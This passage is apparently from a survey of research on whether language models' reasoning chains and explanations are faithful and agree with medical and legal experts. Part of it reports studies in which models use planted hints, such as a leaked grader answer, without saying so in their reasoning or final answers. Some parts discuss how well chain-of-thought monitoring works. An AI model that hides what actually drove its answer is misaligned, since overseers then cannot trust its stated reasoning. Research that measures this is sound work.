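| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

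These rates vary considerably between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study, 59% in one by Chua and Evans (2025), and 74.8% in Young's. Young's suggested explanations are that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. With a second classifier as judge, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 98.9% instead of 68.3%.

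Readers who see only the final answer are also less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer may omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning.

If a hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out a cause. Finding that the chain does mention the hint shows much less, because the chain may still include steps that had no effect on the answer or omit other causes. The test also covers only planted influences, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that each such test is tied to one task or shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that unfaithful chains also occur on ordinary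 prompts without planted hints, though at relatively low rates.

### When a chain carries a hint without naming it

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. For example, a professor's opinion might push a model towards option B. The model may write a chain that stresses the evidence for B without mentioning the professor, then choose B because of what it has written.

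They tested this by separating two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

- The direct effect is the change from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the chain the model wrote without it.
- The indirect effect is the change from supplying the chain the model wrote with the hint, while leaving the hint itself out of the prompt.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. So the chains helped produce the answers rather than just justifying them afterwards. But a reader couldn't have learned from them why the model favoured B, which is what many people want from an explanation.

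Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the success rate reached almost 90% with 16 samples. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would do about as well, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A user normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the success rate hardly rose for other kinds of hint, but it would also hardly rise if the mention rate for those hints were near zero. Their automatic judge was also right only 36% of the time when it reported that a chain mentioned the hint.

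Other evidence suggests that a hint's influence is often settled early. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on models' internal states, recorded before the models had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether a model would use a hint as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning did.

### Editing or deleting steps

Other tests change the chain and check whether the answer changes. In the correct solution to the fraction exercise, a researcher could replace 5x = 6x − 14 with 5x = 6x − 20 and let the model continue. If the model answers 20, it is using the equation, but if it still answers 14, it may have reached its answer without it.

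The reasoning in a sound explanation may have been one of several routes to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model explaining why √144 is 12. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the answer, because the model can also recall it. An edited explanation may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer might reflect confusion rather than reliance on the missing step.

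The result also depends on how hard the question is for the model. Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured how much models needed their chains, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. A large model may score low because it can answer without writing anything down. On problems too hard for that, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the chain, which is probably the best general reason to expect faithful chains. But better answers don't prove that the words in the chain matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved with meaningless filler such as rows of dots.

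*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter edit. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers again given the new version. The original explanation counts as faithful if the prediction switches to that different answer. But a model that gives whatever answer the supplied explanation supports would pass every time, however it reached its original answer.

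These tests often disagree with the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava replaced chains that had failed the hint test with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% with larger models. A "faithfulness score" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

### Predicting what the model will do next

The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a test that does not involve tricking the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that an accurate explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model's explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's age was decisive, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

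In the experiment, a second language model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly changed question. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They reached the same conclusion when they used the reasoning chains instead of the explanations written for users.

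Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it avoids active measures when both options would kill the same number of people. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation.

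An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without fully describing how the model computes them. The carry-the-one explanation of 36 + 59 would let an observer predict the model's answer to 37 + 58, although it leaves out the lookup. Mayne and colleagues checked for something similar by swapping in explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better for every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from unrelated models. The unrelated models' explanations therefore provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. The remaining advantage is good evidence that models have some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit doesn't require it.

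An explanation can still be useful without being completely faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggesting that chains of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It treats a chain as a scratchpad and regards complete faithfulness as a very high standard. That view seems right for monitoring, where one revealing line can be enough. It is less helpful when a doctor wants to know whether a particular diagnosis rested on the patient's symptoms.

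### Letting a program compute the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) avoids testing the explanation by changing how the system produces the answer. The language model splits the question into smaller problems, written in prose, and translates each one into a formal language such as Python. An ordinary program then executes the formal steps, and its output is the answer.

For the fraction exercise, the model might write the comment "the fraction equals 2/5" and then an instruction to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The program returns 14. If the model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, the program returns 21/4, and the written steps show exactly how the system reached that answer. The method did better than standard prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, so explanations can be faithful in this way without reducing accuracy.

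Like the guarantee from a machine-checked proof, this one needs no calibration set, but it covers only the path from the formal steps to the answer, not how the model came to write those steps. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, describes the stage in which the model writes them as "stochastic translation". A model that had seen a note giving the answer as 14 could choose an equation that produces 14, and the program would still run normally. The prose comments don't affect how the program runs, so they can disagree with the code beside them.

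*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the problem formulation is correct. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the second stage is faithful even if the formulation is wrong. The answer is then unreliable, as with solver-checked steps, but the program still derived it from the formulation it received. The more serious restriction, as with solvers, is that much reasoning in medicine and law is hard to write as a program.

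### Looking at the computation itself

The multiplication feature that caused the 105 came to light through a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which Zhao and colleagues first released in October 2025. CRV examines what happens inside the network while it writes each step:

1. Researchers replace one type of block in every layer of the model with a transcoder. A transcoder imitates the block's output but has only a few features active at a time, and people can often work out what a feature represents.
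2. For each written step, a program traces influence backwards from the model's output. The result is an attribution graph that links the input words, the active features and the output.
3. The program keeps the parts of the graph with the most influence and summarises them as numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they fire and how densely they connect.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

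On GSM8K, the graphs of correct and faulty steps differed in density, number of active features and other properties, but the two groups overlapped. Faulty steps formed a tight cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, which made many errors look like near misses. Some correct steps lay in a region with no faulty steps. On arithmetic, the strength and influence of individual features were more informative than the shape of the graph.

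The table gives the classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test data | Trained on the same task | Trained on all three tasks | Best result from training on one other task | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.588 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.696 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.626 |

CRV beat every comparison method when Zhao and colleagues trained it on the same task they tested it on, but those methods used only output probabilities and internal states. The comparison didn't include verifiers that read the step, such as process reward models. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, CRV also had to wrongly flag 37% of the correct ones on arithmetic and about 80% on the other two tasks.

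CRV also transfers poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K did worse than chance on true/false logic. Errors in different tasks evidently leave different traces. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes too much computation to be a practical verifier, and present it as a tool for studying errors.

CRV's labels record whether each step is correct, so its accuracy is evidence about soundness, not faithfulness. A classifier could label every step correctly and still not detect that the carry-the-one explanation omits the lookup. Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing faithfulness with their interventions, in which they change a suspected cause and observe what the model writes next. They report two successful corrections, one from suppressing a feature and one from amplifying another. Two cases are too few to show how often the method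 would work, and both were in the model modified with transcoders, which only approximates the original.

### Is there a proved bound on faithfulness?

No published method seems to prove a limit on how often ordinary reasoning chains are unfaithful. A search of preprints since June 2025 found eight papers on faithfulness but none that proves such a limit, although a single search could miss one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), one of the eight, found that the model tended to be less certain of answers that scored as less faithful on the paper's measure. This could help a user decide which chains to distrust, but it doesn't put a limit on how many are unfaithful.

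Split conformal calibration would work for faithfulness as well as for correctness if somebody could label a few hundred chains as faithful or unfaithful. Mathematicians can check whether a step is correct by reading it, but nobody can tell what actually produced an answer by reading the chain. Mayne and colleagues note that true explanations are not observable in practice, and that an average score like theirs may not give enough assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

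The result of a particular test could be certified instead. For Young's 10,276 cases, Hoeffding's bound puts the acknowledgment rate within 1.3 percentage points of 69.7% with 95% confidence, if the cases are independent. But the two classifiers in that study give rates 12.9 points apart on the same chains. The certificate would therefore cover only how often one classifier detects an acknowledgment of five kinds of hint, not how often the chains are faithful.

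## How dependable is the expert standard, and could agreement with it be certified?

Competent physicians often disagree about whether an explanation meets a medical standard, whereas competent markers will almost always agree that 5x = 9x − 20 doesn't follow from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. A score for expert alignment reflects the physicians' disagreement, as well as the form in which the experts wrote down their standard.

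### Four forms of expert standard

T-FIX is a benchmark for expert alignment. Havaldar and colleagues wrote one list of criteria per task with help from specialists, and a language model splits each explanation into claims and uses the list to score them. The sepsis list therefore applies to any new patient. But it covers only what matters for sepsis in general, so it can miss a finding that is decisive for one unusual patient.

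HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, has a separate rubric for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. The criteria can match exactly what one patient needs, but every new conversation requires a new rubric. HealthBench also grades the whole reply, including how well it suits the reader, so a high score is fairly weak evidence about the reasoning.

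Other rubrics for single cases assess the reasoning in more detail. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, present 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria and link each medical claim in a criterion to a passage in a particular version of its source. Ten models answered at least 97% of the questions about guidelines correctly. On real laboratory reports, they earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 17% for matching it to evidence. The matching score is low partly because the response had to name a supporting source. Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, so some responses probably used the right rule without citing it.

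In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) try to make single-case rubrics reusable. They grouped HealthBench criteria about interpreting health data and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each new question, a language model selects the criteria that apply, and its selections matched the human rubrics 83% of the time. Havaldar and colleagues list Health-SCORE among the single-case rubrics, but its criteria are closer to T-FIX's. They still include the instruction not to invent laboratory results, but they omit case details such as the particular result that should have changed the diagnosis.

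A third form is reasoning that practitioners have already written. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,489 cases extracted from published case reports, along with the reasons the clinicians gave. Its measure, reasoning recall, is the share of those reasons that also appear in a model's chain, averaged over cases. In one report, a patient with Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body, developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The clinicians ruled out a recurrence of the disease, a side effect of the drug tacrolimus, and other medical or substance-related causes, and diagnosed schizophrenia. Llama 3.1 8B's chain included one of these three reasons and ended in a different diagnosis. The best model with a readable chain, DeepSeek-R1, had a reasoning recall of 64%.

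Bad reasons don't lower recall, so a chain that lists every possible consideration can score well. Models with longer chains did have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79. Case reports also tend to describe rare or complex illnesses, and an ordinary new patient has no case report.

Finally, experts can read the explanations themselves. They may notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but each new explanation needs its own review. Havaldar and colleagues cite a study in which seven physicians annotated just 18 sepsis explanations.

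| Standard | What it measures | Expert effort | Use on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-wide criteria (T-FIX) | Use of evidence that usually matters for the task | One list per task, plus checks of the scorer | Any case of the same task |
| Single-case rubrics (HealthBench) | Content that physicians want in one reply | A rubric for every case | None without a new rubric |
| Condensed rubrics (Health-SCORE) | General principles behind many rubrics | The original rubrics, plus a review of the grouping | Similar questions |
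| Practitioners' reasoning (MedCaseReasoning) | Overlap with the reasons clinicians published | Already spent, apart from spot checks | Only cases with a published report |
| Direct review | Whatever the reviewer notices | Every explanation | None |

### How often experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In 29,511 cases, two or more physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion, and they disagreed on whether the reply met it in 22.5% of those cases.

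That sounds like good agreement, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did this at random would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for such lucky agreement: it is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here it would be roughly 1 − 22.5/35.4, or 0.36. (This treats every case as having two raters, which is true of 94% of them, and pools all the criteria.)

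Choosing better physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Supplying the missing details would therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation.

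Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, a pathologist's two readings matched only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much this inconsistency contributes to the disagreement in HealthBench.

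Narrower criteria seem to produce better agreement. Three physicians graded 1,296 criteria for Zhao, Yang and colleagues, and their average kappa was 0.81, with each physician measured against the others. They agreed most about calculations. Individual kappas were lower, from 0.48 to 0.69, on whether a response had applied evidence correctly to the patient, which is the judgment closest to expert alignment.

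Lawyers show a similar level of disagreement. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Any two of them gave the same answer 69% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.474. The opinions pose a harder problem, because each case has a dissent that answers the legal question the opposite way from the Court's opinion. A standard built from the Court's opinions alone would give the dissenting justices a low score for expert reasoning.

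Agreement can also fall as the systems improve. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how different clinicians' rubrics ranked the same outputs from a clinical system. The median rank correlation between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments and 0.38 to 0.43 in the last three. One likely reason is that better outputs are closer in quality and so harder to rank.

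### How well model judges match experts

Because experts are expensive, most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges against 9,217 scores from 11 physicians, giving each judge the same rubric the physicians had used. The table shows the share of responses on which two physicians agreed and the share on which the best of three commercial models agreed with physicians.

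| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because a user has to choose a judge before seeing the physicians' scores. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, GPT-5 agreed with physicians on only 30% of responses and Claude on 28%. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences and the most lenient on the emergency cases, so a fixed correction to its scores would not work.

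A small amount of training helped more than better prompts did. Buckley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose on all five tasks, for example from 82% to 92% on the case conferences, and matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three. However, this training teaches the model a particular panel's scoring habits, including any consistent mistakes.

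Other medical results vary with the benchmark. The automated grader that Zhao, Yang and colleagues used agreed with the majority of three physicians at a kappa of 0.86, although all the responses came from one model. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a Macro-F1 of 0.709, near the top of the 0.57 to 0.73 range for physicians compared with each other across themes. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares judges with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions per group, and the judges' scores range from 0.759 for GPT-5.1 to 0.826 for a judge trained for the task.

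A judge can agree well with experts overall and still handle one criterion badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings for only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. This seems essential for expert alignment, because a judge could reliably notice that an explanation mentions age but often misjudge whether it used age correctly.

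The evidence for model judges is weaker in law. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For ten cases, two methods extracted the text that the prediction seemed to depend on, and a legal expert selected passages by hand for comparison. A second expert read all 30 sets of extracts and judged whether each supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one.

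The second expert found that nine of the ten sets from one method failed both tests, as did seven of the ten from the other. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet the method with seven failures had the best scores on the two main measures of faithfulness. This is a clear example of a faithful explanation that an expert would reject, though partly because the expert couldn't read it. Only one expert judged the extracts, so the study doesn't show how much lawyers would agree.

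Three open models then judged the same 30 sets. On sufficiency, Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.40 with the expert, but the sample of 30 documents was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to good agreement. Gemma 2 had a kappa of −0.03, which rose to 0.20 when the prompt included examples of the expert's assessments. Llama's fell to 0.30 with the same examples. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

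Agreement with experts is also of limited use if the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of each case, about 40 words, and scored its answers with their trained judge. It earned at least 80% of the available points on each of the four landmark cases. The cases had not appeared online, so memorization is unlikely to explain the scores. They suggest that such rubrics may reward good guesses. If so, physicians who applied the same rubric faithfully would reward them too.

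### When the experts are wrong

Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then argued, correctly, that a bacterium causes many of them. If specialists had written criteria for grading explanations of ulcers in 1980, an explanation based on infection would have scored close to zero, far below the conventional one.

Treating expert alignment as a measure of relevance, and leaving truth to other checks, doesn't remove the objection, because the ulcer specialists had misjudged relevance itself. T-FIX does work this way to some extent, because it scores a claim by how well it fits the experts' criteria. The age-based claim about the 37-year-old in the earlier sepsis example can therefore get full marks even if the prediction is wrong. This division of work does suggest a sensible way to use the score, which is to have a specialist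 read low-scoring explanations rather than have a program delete them.

Recording the source of each criterion helps with habits that lack evidence. In the benchmark by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, a reviewer can look up the passage behind a criterion and replace the criterion when the guideline changes. Checking sources would not have helped in 1980, when the textbooks were also wrong. Wu and colleagues make a more modest claim for their recall score, which they interpret as adherence to the reasoning patterns of many clinicians rather than to a single gold standard.

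Even a very good model might not settle such disputes without the experts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model predicts ulcers with perfect accuracy and its explanation is perfectly faithful, the explanation may not show what causes them. (Helen Jin is also an author of T-FIX.) Accuracy compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the disease works.

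Suppose a model predicts sepsis from whether a doctor ordered a particular blood test. Doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the prediction could be very accurate, and an explanation that cites the order would be faithful. But ordering the test doesn't cause sepsis, so cancelling it wouldn't protect anyone. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can at most suggest a hypothesis. Even that requires outside support, such as established theory, evidence from systems whose workings are known, or an experiment.

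Their argument concerns methods that explain scientific models after training, but it applies equally to a reasoning chain meant to explain a disease. By the same argument, expert criteria can supply some of the outside support that accuracy and faithfulness lack, but only if they rest on experiments rather than habit. When an accurate model repeatedly relies on something that experts consider irrelevant, the next step is to test its relevance in patients or in a laboratory, as Marshall and Warren's hypothesis required.

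### The number of expert labels a certificate needs

Agreement with experts could in principle be certified. The certificate would put an upper limit on how often a property fails, where the property is something like "a panel of sepsis clinicians would agree with this scorer's verdict". Experts would label a random sample, and the exact binomial bound would convert the number of errors into that limit. The difficulty is the sample size.

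Havaldar and colleagues checked T-FIX's scoring method against human annotators on 35 examples. If the scorer had agreed with the annotators on every one, and the examples were independent, the 90% upper limit on its error rate would be

1 − 0.1^(1/35) = 6.4%

For the 18 sepsis explanations that seven physicians annotated, perfect agreement would give a limit of 12.0%. These limits are the best possible for samples of this size. Agreement on the 35 examples was good but not perfect, and the annotators were machine-learning PhD students whom the experts had trained. The 35 examples also covered seven tasks, and perfect agreement on five examples from a single task, such as sepsis, would give a limit of 37%.

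Counting claims instead of explanations would make the limit misleadingly low. The 35 examples contained 295 claims, and 295 independent successes would give a limit of 0.8%. But claims from one explanation share a patient, a writer and often a misunderstanding, so they aren't independent. A physician who checked MedCaseReasoning's judge found that it was right about 84 of 89 reasons, which would give an upper limit of about 10% if the reasons were independent. Those reasons came from 33 cases, and the judge made a mistake in two of them, so the upper limit on how often it makes at least one mistake in a case is about 15%.

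Certifying a 1% error rate takes at least 230 cases with no errors, even with one threshold fixed in advance. The physicians who checked cases for Wu and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes on each. At that speed, one physician would need between 38 and 77 hours to check 230 cases, and having three physicians check every case would triple the total hours.

Disagreement among the experts separately limits how much agreement can be certified, and extra labels can't remove that limit. When two physicians give opposite verdicts, any judge must disagree with one of them. In HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so even a perfect judge would disagree with a randomly chosen physician about 11% of the time. No valid certificate can guarantee a lower disagreement rate across all cases. A user can avoid the limit by certifying agreement with a majority vote, but then a minority that is right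 counts as wrong.

Changing the panel or the guidelines also breaks exchangeability. A certificate based on one hospital's clinicians doesn't automatically apply to another's, and a new definition of sepsis would require new labels.

### Certifying a judge that can abstain

The other way around the 11% limit is to let the judge withhold its verdict on contested cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, prove a guarantee of this kind for models that compare two pieces of text. With confidence 1 − δ, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a chosen share of the comparisons it decides. The method has four parts:

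1. Show the judge a few preferences from one human annotator and ask which of two new texts is better. Repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the probabilities. The average for the winning text is the judge's confidence.
2. Collect people's preferences for a calibration set of comparisons.
3. Use the calibration set to choose a confidence threshold, testing from strictest to most lenient as FS-floor does.
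4. On new comparisons, accept the verdict if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise pass the comparison to a stronger model, and abstain if the last model isn't confident either.

Models overestimate how much people will agree with them, and simulating several annotators can reduce this error. On one dataset, it cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to about 10 percentage points.

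Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using 500 calibration comparisons, δ set to 10% and a target of 90% agreement. The system decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random data splits, where the guarantee requires at least 90%. GPT-4 without abstention never met the target. Two cheaper models judged more than half of the decided comparisons, so the guarantee didn't depend on using the strongest judge for every comparison.

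These tests used ordinary annotators' preferences about summaries and chatbot replies. The proof holds for specialists' labels too, but collecting 500 labels at 10 to 20 minutes each would take 83 to 167 hours for one task. The judge also tends to abstain on comparisons that people find subjective. In medicine, the certificate would mostly cover explanations on which physicians agree anyway, and a physician would still have to read the others.

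Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, show that the guarantee weakens when the judge has many candidate texts to choose from, because higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement. For one judge choosing among five summaries, the stricter threshold had the lower agreement in 14% of pairs of thresholds. With 20 summaries the figure was 34%, and random ordering would give about 50%. Their remedy is to shortlist a few candidates with split conformal calibration and then choose from the shortlist or abstain. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement. This also assumes that the shortlist becomes more reliable as confidence rises, which held in their experiments but has not been proved.

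*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search step that could suit expert criteria. When the judge is uncertain, it searches and tries again, abstaining only if it is still uncertain. A threshold calibrated on human labels limits the error rate among the verdicts it gives. A medical version could search current guidelines, which would help when the judge lacks a fact but not when physicians disagree about how to apply one.

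### Estimating how often experts would object

A hospital may care less about individual verdicts than about what share of a model's explanations its clinicians would reject. Two methods estimate such a rate from a few expert labels and many judge labels: *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which builds a test with a guaranteed limit on false positives, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Both start from the judge's two error rates. If experts would reject a share θ of explanations, and the judge flags a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the acceptable ones, then the share it flags overall is

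q = θt + (1 − θ)f, so θ = (q − f)/(t − f)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of 10,000 explanations, and we estimate from expert labels that t is 80% and f is 10%. The estimated share that experts would reject is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 14%. But if the 10% came from 5 mistaken flags among 50 acceptable explanations, the exact 95% interval for f runs from 3% to 22%. Even with t known exactly, the share could be anywhere from zero to 22%, and another million judge labels would hardly narrow that range. With 50 mistaken flags among 500 acceptable explanations, the range would shrink to between 10% and 17%.

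## Can expert knowledge be built into the reasoning instead of checked afterwards?

A hospital that learns its clinicians would reject 14% of a model's explanations probably wants better explanations more than a more precise estimate. Developers can bring in expert knowledge earlier by giving the model guidelines or medical facts to reason from, by rewarding steps that agree with retrieved guidelines, or by training the model on experts' grading criteria. All three methods have raised scores, but it is harder to tell whether they have improved the reasoning, because a model can learn to name the right considerations without using them.

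### Supplying the premises

The most direct approach is to put the guideline in the prompt. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a system for blood cancers that gives the model the patient's data and a complete treatment flowchart. The model has to follow the flowchart and list the nodes it passed through. A haematologist can then check whether the recommendation follows from the flowchart. The list doesn't prove that the model reached its recommendation by following those nodes, because the model writes the list itself.

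Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, instead used a knowledge graph to produce training data. A knowledge graph is a network in which the nodes are things such as symptoms and diseases, and the links are known relations between them. They started with about 45,000 medical questions with known answers and a public graph called PrimeKG:

1. GPT-4o picks out the medical terms in the question and in the correct answer, and a program matches them to nodes in the graph.
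2. The program finds the shortest paths from the question's terms to the answer's terms, and GPT-4o keeps the most relevant ones. For one patient, a path runs from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour.
3. GPT-4o writes an explanation from the question, the answer and the paths.
4. GPT-4o answers the question again using only the explanation. If it gets the answer wrong, the program discards the explanation.

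This left 32,682 explanations. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on them raised its average accuracy on eight medical tests from 45.8% to 51.2%. However, fine-tuning the same model on an older set of explanations, which GPT-4o had written without a graph, raised its average to 49.9% and gave better results than the new set on three of the eight tests. The new set's advantage was therefore 1.3 points, and some of that may come from its size rather than the graph, since the older set had only about 20,000 examples.

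Clinicians in seven specialties also compared explanations from the two sets without knowing their source, and those in every specialty preferred the graph-based ones. This is good evidence about the training data but weaker evidence about the trained model, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it wrote those explanations. The trained model has neither the answer nor the graph when it answers a new question. In a worked example, it still begins by listing "reasoning paths", but it generates them without checking the graph, so they look equally well grounded whether or not the graph contains them.

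### Rewarding steps that agree with a guideline

Process reward models need step labels, which are expensive in medicine. A common shortcut is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, then label the step by how often it reaches the right answer. On a hard question, a sound first step can get a low label because every attempt goes wrong later.

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) based the labels on medical documents instead. For each of about 11,700 exam questions, they sampled 16 reasoning chains and retrieved passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical collections. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each step of each chain 1 or 0, using the passages, the question and the correct answer. The labelling cost about $20. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to predict the marks when given the passages but not the correct answer.

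The verifier gives step i a score rᵢ, its estimated probability that the step is correct. A chain of K steps scores only as well as its worst step:

chain score = min(r₁, …, r_K)

One of their cases shows how a retrieved passage can change the result. A pregnant patient has too much amniotic fluid, and the task is to identify the cause. A model's chain gives the cause as posterior urethral valves, which block the fetus's urinary tract. But according to a retrieved passage, this blockage leads to too little fluid, because the urine can't get out. This version of the chain is simplified, and its scores are invented.

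| Step | Score without the passage | Score with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has too much amniotic fluid | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A problem in the fetus can cause this | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Posterior urethral valves cause too much fluid | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The answer is posterior urethral valves | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| **Whole chain** | **0.75** | **0.08** |

Suppose another chain correctly identifies duodenal atresia, a blocked intestine, as the cause and scores 0.70 with or without the passage. The system picks this chain over the wrong one only when it has the passage.

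These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 64 chains per question on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

| How the system chooses an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain, on average | 68.8% |
| Majority vote | 74.9% |
| Chain with the highest verifier score | 77.0% |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 78.2% |

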